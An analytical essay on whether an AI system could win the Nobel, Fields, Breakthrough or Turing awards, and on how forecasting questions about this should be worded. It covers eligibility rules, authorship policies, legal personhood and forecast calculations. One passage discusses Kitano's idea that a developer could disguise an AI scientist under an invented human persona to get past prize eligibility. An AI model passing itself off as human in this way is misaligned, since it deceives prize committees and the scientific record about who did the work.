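A Fields Medal for the number theorist would not show that the AI had supplied the decisive ideas. The medal honours a person's existing work and promise, and this winner might have deserved it for earlier papers. The award could even be evidence against an AI-made discovery, depending on how the committee assigns credit. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go only to indispensable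 human input, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive reformulation or creating a concept. A committee that followed this rule would give the number theorist a medal only if the human share of the work was outstanding, and the case for one would weaken as the AI's share grew.

The committee might also reward people for explaining or exploring mathematics that AI has proved. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants "motivated explanations" to earn the kind of academic credit that new proofs have earned in the past. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, wants departments to hire people who keep exploring a subject after AI has settled its famous problems. If the Fields committee came to share these priorities, it could give a medal to the person who made sense of an AI's proof. The award would then depend on an AI-made discovery that the citation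 might barely mention.

As with a Nobel Prize, the evidence of who did what would be in the paper, but that evidence may not help much. In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts calls the people who write papers with AI-assisted proofs "machine operators" and finds their disclosures far too thin. A line crediting a model with proving three of the lemmas does not explain the method, which Huiberts would like described in closer to a full page.

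The absence of a medal would show even less. The person who directed the proof might be 41 and so too old, or the committee might want to honour other fields that year. Four medals every four years are also too few to keep up with AI's discoveries. Calegari counts more than 700 research papers in OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 alone. He thinks some were wrong and most were badly written, but he also found "tremendous ideas" in them and thinks AI is now undeniably capable of groundbreaking work.

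### The dispute over credit for machines

Whether a committee would want to honour AI-made work depends on what mathematicians think a proof is for. On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists gave their answer in a statement that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reported that three days earlier OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

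The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until it fitted into a textbook. If companies mass-produce solutions and rush to announce them, a solution is no longer a reliable sign of insight, and the earlier work behind the ideas may go uncited.

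The statement does not mention prizes for AI, but it suggests what a future committee may look for. According to the Union's lists, nine of the 25 signatories have served on a Fields committee, and a tenth, Ngô Bảo Châu, withdrew from the 2026 committee over a conflict of interest. People with these views might well pass over a correct proof from which they learned nothing.

Others could judge differently. Timothy Gowers, a medallist who served on the 2010 committee, agreed with much of the statement but declined to sign it. Some mathematicians want understanding mainly in order to solve problems, while others do the reverse. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) explains that he belongs to the first group and did not want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong.

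*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains blunter replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind thinks the objections "will not age well". He writes that AI disrupts a value system that gives prizes to whoever first solves a difficult problem, but that if celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is itself a discovery. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but complains that they missed the chance to reform how mathematics rewards people. He finds it odd to blame machines for producing papers efficiently when universities spent decades counting them.

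The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, from a 16-member working group, holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans, for two reasons. First, mathematics depends on specific authors who answer for the correctness of their results. Second, an AI system draws on a vast amount of human work, often without citing it, so crediting the system would hide the people who made its results possible. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues similarly for science in general that an AI agent cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible for what it contributes.

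The second reason has a weakness. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman points out that authors normally cite the results they use directly, not the older results behind those. Earlier human contributions therefore go uncited as the chain of results grows, whether or not anyone credits a machine.

Anthropic lists Claude as the author of mathematics papers, while OpenAI signs as a company, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The best argument for naming the model is accuracy. If Claude found the proof, a human who signs alone takes credit for an idea they did not have. Naming the model also makes it easier for later judges to tell AI-made discoveries from human ones. But it is good advertising too, which is a reason to check the byline rather than accept it as proof of who did the work. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026),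 András Juhász of Oxford defends machine discovery more generally, arguing that the aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether people, AI or both together make the discoveries.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. A byline records who had the idea and who will answer for it if it is wrong. An AI can plausibly have the idea but cannot, at present, answer for it. A medal mostly recognizes having the idea, so the argument from responsibility is weaker against giving an AI a medal than against naming it as an author. The Union has nevertheless endorsed a declaration that denies machines both.

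## Who can win a Breakthrough Prize or a Turing Award

The Breakthrough Prizes and the Turing Award have simpler rules than the Nobel Prizes, with no founder's will to interpret and no age limit. The Breakthrough Prizes, worth $3 million each, cover fundamental physics, the life sciences and mathematics. The investor Yuri Milner and his wife Julia created the private foundation that runs them. The Turing Award, worth $1 million, comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society.

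### Three sets of Breakthrough rules

The Breakthrough Prize in physics has the loosest terms. Under its *Rules*, anyone can nominate a candidate online, except themselves, and "any number of people" can share the prize. The rules do not mention candidates who have died. They allow a "person" to win more than once but do not define the word.

The foundation can also give a special physics prize at any time, without nominations, so it could honour an AI-made discovery within weeks. But a special prize can also reward a whole career. The theorist David Gross received one in 2026 for "a lifetime of groundbreaking contributions", according to Breakthrough Prize's *David J. Gross*. A question about discoveries should therefore specify whether special prizes count.

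The Breakthrough Prize's *Rules* for mathematics are closer to those of the Fields Medal. They provide for one prize a year, for "a single person's contribution", and the committee may split it only in exceptional circumstances, when it honours joint work. They do not provide for a special prize.

The life sciences fall in between. There the Breakthrough Prize's *Rules* let the committee award the prize jointly to several people, "including to collaborations". When the prize began in 2013, BioPharm International reported that any number of scientists could share it. *Breakthrough Prize*, a description by the European academies' federation, ALLEA, gives a stricter and apparently later rule, under which all the prizes were individual. The foundation therefore seems to have narrowed the rule and then widened it again, so it could probably also open a prize to AI systems without asking anyone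 else.

In all three fields, a nomination needs basic biographical information, a third party's letter of recommendation, and citations from an academic publishing database. Someone nominating Heron, the AI system in the invented dementia case, could write the biography and ask a neurologist for the letter. The citations would be a problem if Heron's papers named only the two biologists as authors, but there would be no obvious obstacle on the form if they also named Heron, as Anthropic's mathematics papers name Claude. It is less clear whether an engineer could nominate a model built by their own company, since the rules ban self-nomination but do not specify how far the ban extends.

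A question about whether anyone will nominate an AI for a Breakthrough Prize would be worthless, because one enthusiast with a cooperative colleague could submit a nomination in an afternoon.

Unlike the Nobel rules, the life sciences rules also exclude citations more than 15 years old. Heron's 2030 paper could support a nomination only until 2045, although later papers might replace it.

Past winners of the Breakthrough Prize choose the new ones. Breakthrough Prize (2026), the call for nominations for the 2027 prizes, lists 33 committee members in physics, 15 in mathematics and about 80 in the life sciences. The list already includes Jean Bennett, Katherine High and Albert Maguire, who won a 2026 prize for a gene therapy against an inherited form of blindness. If an AI won, the foundation would have to decide whether to invite it to help choose the next winners.

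The Breakthrough Prize committees already include people closely connected to the debate about AI. Terence Tao, who posted the Fields medallists' statement on AI in mathematics, is on the mathematics committee. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who won a Breakthrough Prize for AlphaFold, are on the life sciences committee.

The call describes the physics winners as an "individual or individuals" and allows anyone to nominate "another person". This wording implies human candidates, but it does not exclude machines as explicitly as the Chern Medal's requirement of "natural persons" does.

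### A prize with 13,508 winners

The 2025 physics prize shows what can happen without a limit of three. It honoured four groups of physicists working at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Columbia University's *Congratulations to the ATLAS Collaboration on being awarded the 2025 Breakthrough Prize* (2025) puts the total at 13,508 people. Breakthrough Prize's *Laureates* divides the winners and the money as follows:

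| Collaboration | Winners | Share of the prize | Share per winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 5,345 | $1,000,000 | $187 |
| CMS | 4,550 | $1,000,000 | $220 |
| ALICE | 1,869 | $500,000 | $268 |
| LHCb | 1,744 | $500,000 | $287 |
| Total | 13,508 | $3,000,000 | $222 |

The last column is only a calculation, because no winner received any of the money. After consulting the leaders of the experiments, the foundation donated the whole sum to the CERN & Society Foundation for grants for doctoral students to do research at CERN. Four people who had led the collaborations accepted the prize at a ceremony in the Los Angeles area.

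The foundation honoured the researchers who co-wrote papers based on data from the collider's second run and published between 2015 and 15 July 2024. It did not try to work out who had contributed most. In 2026, by contrast, the Nobel committee named only Francis Halzen and passed over the other members of IceCube.

A prize with no limit on the number of winners removes one objection to honouring an AI, since no human scientist would have to give up a place. It could also let an AI win without discovering anything. Suppose that a future collaboration lists an AI system among 5,000 authors because it cleaned the data, and that the foundation again honours every author. Read literally, that rule would make the AI a laureate. The same rule would exclude an AI that had supplied the decisive idea if the collaboration did not list it as an author.

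It is unclear whether the 2025 winners were people or organisations. CERN says the prize went to the four collaborations, while the foundation describes the winners as the co-authors and names each of them on its website. A question about whether an organisation will win a Breakthrough Prize could therefore resolve either way on the same award.

The 2026 Breakthrough physics prize went to another large team, the Muon g-2 Collaboration, which measures the magnetism of a short-lived particle called the muon. GeekWire reported that hundreds of researchers from 31 institutions shared the prize and four of them took the stage.

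### The Turing Award

ACM gives the Turing Award to "an individual selected for contributions of a technical nature", according to the University of Illinois' *Turing Award* page. The contributions should be of "lasting and major technical importance to the computer field".

People have shared the Turing Award despite the word "individual". Wikipedia's *Turing Award* counts 81 winners as of 2026. There have been 60 annual awards since the first, for 1966, so many must have had more than one winner. The latest winners are Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard, whom ACM honoured for helping to found quantum information science (Banks, 2026, *Quantum physicists Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard win $1m Turing Award*).

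The Turing Award's wording, "an individual", suggests that an organisation cannot win it, although people can share it. ACM's *Call for Awards Nominations* describes the Eugene L. Lawler Award, for humanitarian work, as open to "an individual or group", and ACM could have used the same phrase for the Turing Award if it had wanted groups to win. This evidence is not conclusive, because ACM already ignores the singular in "an individual" whenever it honours two people.

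ACM's *Conflict of Interest Guidelines* prevent the society's senior officers and members of an award committee from nominating or endorsing candidates for the Turing Award, although the University of Illinois lists no restriction on who may nominate. Self-nomination also seems to be ruled out, because ACM reserves the word "prize" for contests in which people can nominate themselves, and the Turing is an award.

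According to the eligibility text that the University of Guelph reproduces, a Turing Award nomination has to identify one outstanding technical achievement as the main claim to the award and include letters from prominent people in the field with clear evidence of lasting impact. An older call for nominations in Communications of the ACM, from when the award was worth $250,000, asked for a curriculum vitae, a letter from the nominator and at least three supporting letters.

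Because ACM asks for one main achievement, the Turing Award looks better suited to a discovery milestone than the Fields Medal, which honours people rather than pieces of work. But Turing Award citations can still be broad. ACM honoured Bennett and Brassard for their "essential role in establishing the foundations" of a whole field, not only for the method of secure communication they introduced in 1984. The award is also slow because ACM requires evidence of lasting impact. It announced their award 42 years after they introduced the method.

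ACM's eligibility text does not mention candidates who have died. Bennett and Brassard's 1984 work drew on the insights of their collaborator Stephen Wiesner, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Congratulations to 2025 ACM A.M. Turing Award Recipients*. Wiesner has since died and did not share their 2025 award. This is consistent with a practice of honouring only the living, but the committee may have judged the contributions differently.

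The year of a Turing Award can also be ambiguous, because ACM announced the 2025 award in March 2026 and presents each award in June. A question about "the 2026 Turing Award" could mean the award for 2026, which ACM has yet to announce, or the 2025 award, which it announced in 2026. Whoever writes the question should give the date by which ACM must announce the award.

### When building AI is the normal reason to win

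The Turing Award has a problem as a milestone that the other three prizes mostly avoid, because it honours computing, whose normal scope includes building AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, won in 1969. The 2018 award went to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, and the 2024 award to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

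Awards for building AI are not evidence that an AI has discovered anything. Minsky won the Turing Award in 1969, 40 years before the main paper on King's robot Adam. If "AI wins a Turing Award" means an award for building AI, the milestone was met that year, so there is nothing left to forecast.

It is better to require that the award be for an AI-made discovery, but in computing the same award can also be for building AI. If an AI system invented a better way to train other AI systems and the engineers who ran it won the Turing Award, they would have won it both for building AI and for an AI-made discovery. The citation could be the same as if the engineers had thought of the method themselves.

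An award for a result outside AI would be easier to judge. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved a 1979 conjecture in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. If ACM honoured people for such a proof, the award would clearly not be for building the AI. A question could therefore count only awards whose citation names a result that is not an AI method. Resolving it would still require separate evidence of who supplied the decisive ideas.

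### ACM's rules on AI authors

ACM's publication policy is the best guide to how the society might assign credit for such work, although it governs papers, not awards. The *Policy on Authorship* (ACM, 2023) requires each author to be "an identifiable human being" who has made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the paper. ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions* rule out AI tools as authors "under any conditions". ACM also refuses collective authorship because it wants to hold each individual accountable.

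Accountability explains only part of the policy. An author who dies before publication can still be listed on the paper with the permission of their estate or next of kin, even though they cannot answer for mistakes. Under these rules, a dead author still has the standing of a human contributor, which an AI lacks.

The 2023 rules could leave an AI-made discovery without any eligible author. ACM's guidance barred papers that were "primarily the result of the tool's generative capabilities". A person who had only started the system would not have made a substantial intellectual contribution. The strict reading of Nobel's will leads to the same result.

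ACM has since relaxed its policy on AI. ACM FAccT (2026), the author guide for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, refers to a new version from May 2026. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, shows that ACM no longer tries to limit the use of AI in research. Authors must describe in detail, in the methods section, any use of AI that bears directly on their conclusions, but they no longer have to disclose AI help with the writing.

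Human authors remain accountable for everything in the paper, whatever its source. Under the FAccT guide, they cannot transfer their responsibility to an AI system or share it with one. The new policy therefore lets an AI do more of the work but gives it none of the standing that a candidate for ACM's Turing Award would presumably need.

The requirement about methods sections may be more useful to forecasters than the ban on AI authors. A Turing citation might name two people and a theorem, but a good methods section would explain what their AI system contributed. The explanation depends on the authors' honesty, and the requirement does not cover results that AI companies publish outside ACM's journals and conferences.

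### The four prizes compared

| | Nobel science prizes | Fields Medal | Breakthrough Prizes | Turing Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording about persons | "The person" in the will, "persons" in the statutes | "An individual mathematician" | "People" in physics, "a single person's contribution" in mathematics, people and collaborations in the life sciences | "An individual" |
| Number of winners | At most three per prize | Two to four medals, none shared | Any number in physics, normally one in mathematics, no stated limit in the life sciences | No stated maximum, and people often share it |
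| Deceased candidates | Excluded, unless they die after the announcement | No mention in the eligibility rule, which sets only an age limit | No mention | No mention in the eligibility text |
| Nomination | Qualified nominators only, and no self-nomination | Not essential, because the committee can choose someone nobody nominated | Anyone except the candidate, and not needed for a special physics prize | Almost anyone, with supporting letters |
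| Frequency | Yearly | Every four years | Yearly, with special physics prizes at any time | Yearly |
| Who could admit an AI | No single body, if it takes an amendment to the statutes | The International Mathematical Union | The Breakthrough Prize Foundation | ACM |

The Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics is the least restrictive. The foundation would have to interpret "people" broadly enough to include an AI, but it would not need a nomination or the agreement of other institutions, and the prize has no three-winner limit.

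This freedom makes the prize a weaker measure of AI's ability. The foundation promotes its awards as "The Oscars of Science" and holds an annual gala to build public support for research. It could honour an AI partly as a gesture, long before the AI had done anything comparable to the work of past winners. Counting that award as a discovery milestone would overstate the AI's ability. The Nobel rules make such a gesture much harder.

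Prizes appeal partly because their judges have no stake in the forecast. That is harder to assume for the Breakthrough Prize, whose listed founders include Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. Both companies develop AI. Committees, not the founders, choose the winners, but an award to a Google or Meta system would still invite suspicion. The Turing Award has a similar problem because Google funds it.

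The physics prize is also much less famous than a Nobel, so a forecast tied to it would need more explanation. And if the committee honoured a whole collaboration again, we could tell very little about what an AI had done from its name on the list of winners.

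## Whether an award to an AI is impossible

The argument that no AI can ever win a Nobel Prize fits in three lines:

1. Nobel Prizes go to persons.
2. An AI system is not a person.
3. So no AI system can win a Nobel Prize.

The argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but the first premise is false as stated, the second depends on what counts as a person, and the word "can" has several meanings. If the argument were sound, a forecaster should answer "never" to any question about an award to an AI, regardless of news about AI's abilities.

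### Testing the argument

The first premise is false because the Peace Prize has gone to organisations at least 30 times. A more accurate premise, from Scientific American, is that only living people, organisations and institutions are currently eligible. The second premise then has to be that an AI system is neither a person nor an organisation, which seems true today. Heron, the AI system in the invented dementia case, for example, is software that an organisation owns. So the argument still works with the corrected premises, but only as a claim about the current rules.

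Someone who says that an AI cannot win may mean any of these things:

- **The text forbids it.** A rule excludes AI systems, and anyone who wants to honour one has to change the rule first.
- **Practice is against it.** The rules may leave room for an AI, but the judges have always chosen humans and show no sign of stopping.
- **Nobody has decided to allow it yet.** The judges have the power to name an AI, and the obstacle lasts only until they use it.

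Patent law contains a clear textual bar to AI inventors. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that an applicant could not name an AI system as an inventor under the Patents Act 1977. The United States also requires inventors to be natural persons, as King notes. Among the prizes, the Chern Medal has the closest equivalent, since its statutes require recipients to be natural persons.

The Nobel rules are less definite. A literal reading of "the person" in Nobel's will excludes an AI, but the Nobel Foundation's statutes do not define the word and forbid appeals. In practice, the exclusion therefore depends on how the prize's judges read the will. If the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences named Heron, a rival who thought the will forbade the award could not appeal. The Foundation might still refuse to pay, or someone might challenge the award under Swedish law on foundations, and it is hard to predict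 how either dispute would end.

All 355 Nobel science prizes have gone to individual humans, but this is weaker evidence against an award to an AI than it looks, because for nearly all of that time the committees had no AI candidates to consider. Stronger evidence comes from how they treated organisations. The committees apparently had the power to honour large scientific collaborations, which were strong candidates, but still chose individuals.

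Some of the laureates Grove interviewed in July 2026 expect people to keep getting the credit. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize, expects the prize for future AI-assisted research to go to the people who created the system. Stefan Hell, who won in 2014, argues that a discovery requires someone to recognise its importance, confirm it in the laboratory and make the world take notice. He compares an AI without human guidance to the Vikings, who reached America nearly 500 years before Columbus but changed nothing.

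Hell's argument works only while the AI needs a human to lead the discovery. Craig Mello, a laureate in medicine, predicted that AI might eventually run entire research programmes without human input. A committee would then have to choose between the AI, its owner and nobody. Until then, a committee that dislikes the idea of a machine laureate can honour the eligible person closest to the work, without having to interpret any rule.

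The wording of the Fields Medal and the Turing Award does not fully rule out an AI, so the main obstacle is the attitude of the organizations that award them, the International Mathematical Union and the Association for Computing Machinery. Giving the Breakthrough Prize in physics to an AI would require little more than a decision to do so.

### How far the replies go

The simplest reply to the claim that an AI cannot win a Nobel prize is that a clause lets a prize-awarding body honour an institution or association. A winner therefore need not be human, but the clause covers only the organisation behind an AI. If the Academy gave the chemistry prize to the company that owns Heron, the company would remain the laureate even if it sold Heron a week later. A resolution criterion should state explicitly that such a prize is not an award to an AI.

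Writing for the University of Bath, Nello Cristianini asks whether a prize open to institutions could include other non-human entities, which would extend the same clause. He names two conditions for a machine to win, legal personhood and a good enough scientific contribution, and considers neither impossible. He suggests that the matter could come down to "technicalities and legalities". His question is a fair challenge to anyone who rests the whole case on the word "person", but on an ordinary reading the clause does not cover software.

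Cristianini also wonders whether machines might compete "as junior partners to humans". A committee might find this easier to accept than a machine winning alone. A joint prize would be an award to an AI if the Academy listed the machine among the laureates, but not if it only mentioned the machine in the citation.

Changing the rules would be the most complete solution, because it could remove the wording that stands in the way of an award to an AI. An amendment to the Nobel Foundation's statutes needs the support of more than one prize-awarding body, but it need not take long, because a body that does not give its opinion within four months cannot delay the decision.

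The Academy also has its own regulations for physics and chemistry, and a separate procedure for changing them. Under the Nobel Foundation's published text, members of the Academy, members of its Nobel committees and the Foundation's board can all propose changes. The two committees give a joint opinion, and then the Academy's physics and chemistry classes give theirs. If the Academy approves the change, the board must confirm it, and in some cases a government agency must also give permission. But these regulations cover matters such as who may nominate, and it is doubtful that they could override the Foundation's statutes on who may win. There is also no public sign that anyone entitled to propose a change wants one.

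Legal personhood would not settle whether an AI could win a Nobel prize. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues against treating AI systems either as natural persons or as juristic ones, such as companies, and counts at least four US states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. The European Parliament suggested an "electronic personality" for AI in 2017, but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a survey of US court decisions that found little support among judges for expanding legal personhood. The most concrete current proposal is a draft Delaware law for an "artificial intelligence company" managed by an AI agent. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), such a company could own property, sue and be sued in its own name, but would have a single human or corporate member. The proposal had not reached the state legislature by 19 November 2026, when Quinn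 (2026) described it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Even if it passes, it will create a type of company, and no company has won a Nobel science prize. If a company managed by an AI did win, the AI might decide how to spend the money, but the company would be the laureate. The Nobel statutes also do not make legal personality the test, so a committee could honour or reject an AI with or without it.

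### An AI under a human name

An AI might also get past the eligibility rules if nobody knew it was an AI. Kitano, who proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although nobody had met the author. He suggests that a developer could similarly invent a human persona for an AI scientist and register it for an ORCID iD, the identifier that links researchers to their publications. The developer might do this to demonstrate the technology or promote a product. Kitano thinks it would then be "almost impossible to distinguish" the AI from a human scientist, and he expects someone to develop a detection system like the interrogation in the film *Blade Runner*.

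He adds that the challenge "shall be considered practically achieved" once the Nobel committee is alerted to possible confusion about who the candidates are, even if the AI does not win.

The Nobel rules might not stop such a persona early on. A professor could nominate "Dr Heron" in good faith based on the papers, and the winner could miss the ceremony and still keep the prize. But the committee would probably become suspicious of a scientist with no former teachers, students or colleagues. The statutes provide no procedure for withdrawing a prize if the deception is discovered only after the announcement. The Foundation's board let Ralph Steinman's award stand in 2011 because the Nobel Assembly had acted in good faith, but it would have less reason to protect an award obtained by deception.

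Kitano's remark would make a poor resolution criterion. Anyone could alert the committee by sending it a letter, even if the AI had discovered nothing, and a genuine alert could stay in the committee's closed files for at least 50 years.

The remark also conflicts with the standard set by King, another organiser of the Challenge. King asks for work of Nobel importance from "a process whose machine contribution is clear", with the human contributions fixed and recorded before anyone knows the result. Disguising an AI scientist makes its contribution harder to establish, because the persona could equally be a front for a dozen human chemists. King suggests the more open approach of giving an AI system a persistent, citable identity in the record of a paper's contributors, while humans vouch for the paper's integrity.

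A question about an award to an AI should not, by default, count an AI that won while disguised as a person, because the prize-awarding body would think it was honouring a person. There could be an exception if that body later confirmed that the laureate was an AI and let the award stand, since it would then have knowingly accepted a machine as a winner. In that case, the question should use the date of the confirmation.

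The disguise matters much less for a question about a prize-quality discovery. It even helps, because the judges would have assessed the work without knowing that it came from a machine. The discovery should count if the developer's records show that the AI supplied the decisive ideas. Its date should be when experts accepted the result as important, even if they only learned years later that an AI had made it.

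### The Metaculus question

The best-known wording of the literal question appears on the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022) opened on 26 March 2022, accepts forecasts until 2100 and has a scheduled resolution date of 1 January 2200. Undated copies show three different medians:

| Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Chance of a date after 2199 |
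|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | December 2045 | April 2031 to January 2141 | 18.7% |
| 69 | June 2039 | November 2029 to 2081 | 13.6% |
| 70 | December 2041 | June 2030 to 2088 | Not shown |

The middle row comes from another copy of the same Metaculus page. The last row comes from a list of similar questions beside *When will a Nobel Prize be awarded for COVID19-related accomplishments?* (citizen, 2021). If the number of forecasters only grew, the median date first moved earlier by six and a half years, then later by two and a half.

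None of the copies includes the resolution criteria, and a search did not find them elsewhere, so it is unclear what event the median forecasts refer to. The title suggests an award to an AI, and Metaculus requires titles to match the criteria. But the criteria might also count a prize that people receive for an AI-made discovery, or require the judge to ignore the eligibility rules.

On the literal reading, a median of December 2045 means an even chance that a committee will have named a machine by then, contrary to its practice since 1901. If the criteria ignore eligibility, the same date is fairly cautious compared with Sam Rodriques's forecast of a Nobel-standard finding by 2030. Anyone who quotes 2039 or 2045 as the date when AI will do Nobel-quality science is assuming that the criteria ignore eligibility, probably without having seen them.

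Even if the literal reading is correct, a median forecast does not show when forecasters expect AI to make a deserving discovery. One forecaster might expect the discovery in 2027, followed by 18 years of argument about eligibility. Another might expect the discovery in 2043 and an award two years later. Both would answer 2045, despite disagreeing by 16 years about when AI will make the discovery.

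### What the yearly chance of a rule change does to a forecast

A simple calculation shows how much a forecast can depend on the institution. The example is illustrative, and the percentages are assumptions.

Suppose that an AI makes a deserving discovery in 2027 and that eligibility is the only obstacle to a prize. Each year from 2028, there is a fixed chance *p* that the AI becomes eligible, either because the rules are amended or because a committee reads them generously, and it wins that same year. The chance that it has won within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 2%, the chance of an award in the 13 years from 2028 to 2040 is 1 − 0.98<sup>13</sup>, or about 23%. The median wait, after which the chance of an award reaches 50%, is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*) years.

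| Yearly chance that the rules open | Chance of an award by the end of 2040 | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 69 years |
| 2% | 23% | 34 years |
| 5% | 49% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 75% | 6.6 years |

The AI is equally capable in every row. The date of the discovery doesn't affect the chance of an award by 2040, provided that the discovery comes before then. If it came eight years later, in 2035, and *p* were still 2% in every year from 2028, the chance would still be 23%, because there would be the same 13 years in which the rules could open to AI. Raising *p* from 2% to 10% more than triples the chance, so the forecast reflects how likely the institution is to change its rules rather than how fast AI progresses.

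A fair objection is that the two are connected, because a committee would feel more pressure to admit an AI after a great discovery than before one. If *p* is 2% until the discovery and 10% afterwards, the chance of an award by the end of 2040 is 75% for a discovery in 2027 and 54% for one at the end of 2034. The forecast then contains some information about AI, but a reader still could not tell whether a low number reflected doubts about AI or about the committee.

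A realistic value for *p* is hard to choose. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, divides one by the number of trials plus two. If each of the 125 years since the first prizes is a trial in which no committee admitted a machine, the yearly chance is 1 in 127, or about 0.8%. That gives roughly a 10% chance of an award by the end of 2040. But in most of those years nobody could have proposed a machine, so 0.8% is probably too low for a year in which a deserving one exists.

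The calculation also leaves out the usual wait for a prize, which has averaged 20 years. Yaghi told Grove that AI would not shorten this wait much, because a committee needs time to see that a discovery is "not just a flash in the pan". The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a committee could name an AI but would prefer a human. Both omissions make the percentages in the table too high.

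The same formula can reproduce the Metaculus medians without any uncertainty about AI. A forecaster who was sure a deserving discovery would exist by the end of 2027 would get a median of December 2045 if *p* were just under 4%, and June 2039 if it were just under 6%. So a small change of opinion about the prize bodies could explain the whole difference between the two copies.

But a fixed yearly chance cannot explain the long tail. At 4% a year, the chance that an AI would still have no award after 2199 is about one in a thousand, far below the 18.7% in the first copy. Some forecasters must think an AI will not win for centuries, if ever. They may regard the rules as permanent, doubt that AI will become capable enough, or expect the prizes to end first.

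Posing two separate questions would distinguish doubts about the rules from doubts about AI. The first could be when a prize-awarding body will declare an AI eligible. The second could be about the discovery itself and include an eligibility waiver, under which the judge would ignore the rules on who may win and consider only whether the work merits the prize.

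## How earlier forecasting questions tied to prizes were resolved

On 8 and 9 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced two Nobel Prizes for work on AI. Chemistry World's *Did AI just win the Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry?* noted that many people commenting on X thought the prizes recognised AI itself, not the laureates. Those people might have answered yes to a forecasting question about whether "AI" would win a Nobel Prize by the end of 2024, although no machine had received one.

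### What the prizes for AI honoured

John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the physics prize equally "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". A neural network consists of connected nodes, loosely modelled on brain cells, and learns as the connections grow stronger or weaker. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024) on the prize explains that Hopfield used the physics of magnetic materials to invent a network that stores images as low-energy states. Given a distorted image, the network updates its nodes step by step to lower its energy until it finds the most similar stored image. Hinton built on this network to make the Boltzmann machine, which learns the typical features of its data from examples.

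The laureates themselves made the discoveries named in the physics citation, which concern how to make machines learn. Ellen Moons, who chaired the physics committee, mentioned that physicists now use neural networks to develop new materials, but only to show how useful the laureates' work had been.

The chemistry prize is a harder case. Half of it went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and the other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind "for protein structure prediction". A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and researchers had tried to predict those shapes since the 1970s. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024), Hassabis and Jumper presented AlphaFold2 in 2020 and have used it to predict the structures of virtually all 200 million known proteins.

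This was an award for building AI. The Academy honoured two people for developing a model that solved an old problem, and people had chosen the problem and designed the model. There is also a case for calling it an award for an AI-made discovery, since the AI arguably supplied the decisive step for any one of the structures the model predicted, but the Academy did not single out any structure.

The Breakthrough Prize that Hassabis and Jumper won two years earlier was more clearly for developing an AI method than for a discovery made by AI. The Breakthrough Prize Foundation's *Winners Of The 2023 Breakthrough Prizes* (2022) honours them "for developing a deep learning AI method". In the same year, two sleep researchers won "for discovering" what causes narcolepsy. If an AI had found that cause, a prize for the finding would have been an award for an AI-made discovery. The wording of a citation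 is therefore a useful first clue, but not a reliable one, because the 2024 physics citation mentions "discoveries" that no AI made.

The University of Bath article on the 2024 prizes described AI as "central to the discoveries honoured by both awards". That description is reasonable, but using it as a resolution criterion would produce a false yes. The article also predicts many more Nobel Prizes for researchers who use AI tools, which would make a criterion that requires only AI involvement even easier to meet.

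The choice of prize also affects when a question resolves. A question about "a major science prize" for AlphaFold could have resolved in September 2022, when the Breakthrough Prize was announced, but a question about the Nobel could not have resolved until October 2024. Hassabis and Jumper also won the Gairdner and Lasker awards for AlphaFold in 2023, according to TNQ, which hosted lectures by Jumper.

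### A question about AlphaFold that worked

The Metaculus question *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize* had a deadline at the end of 2029 and resolved yes. Its page shows 45 forecasters and a community forecast of 99%, though some of those forecasts may have been made after the prize was announced.

A question with the same title on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, is a better guide to what people expected. It gave a probability of 43% after the release of AlphaFold 3 and before the prize. It would resolve yes if the official Nobel website listed AlphaFold's creators as winners in any category by the end of 2029, "specifically for their contributions to their iteration of AlphaFold".

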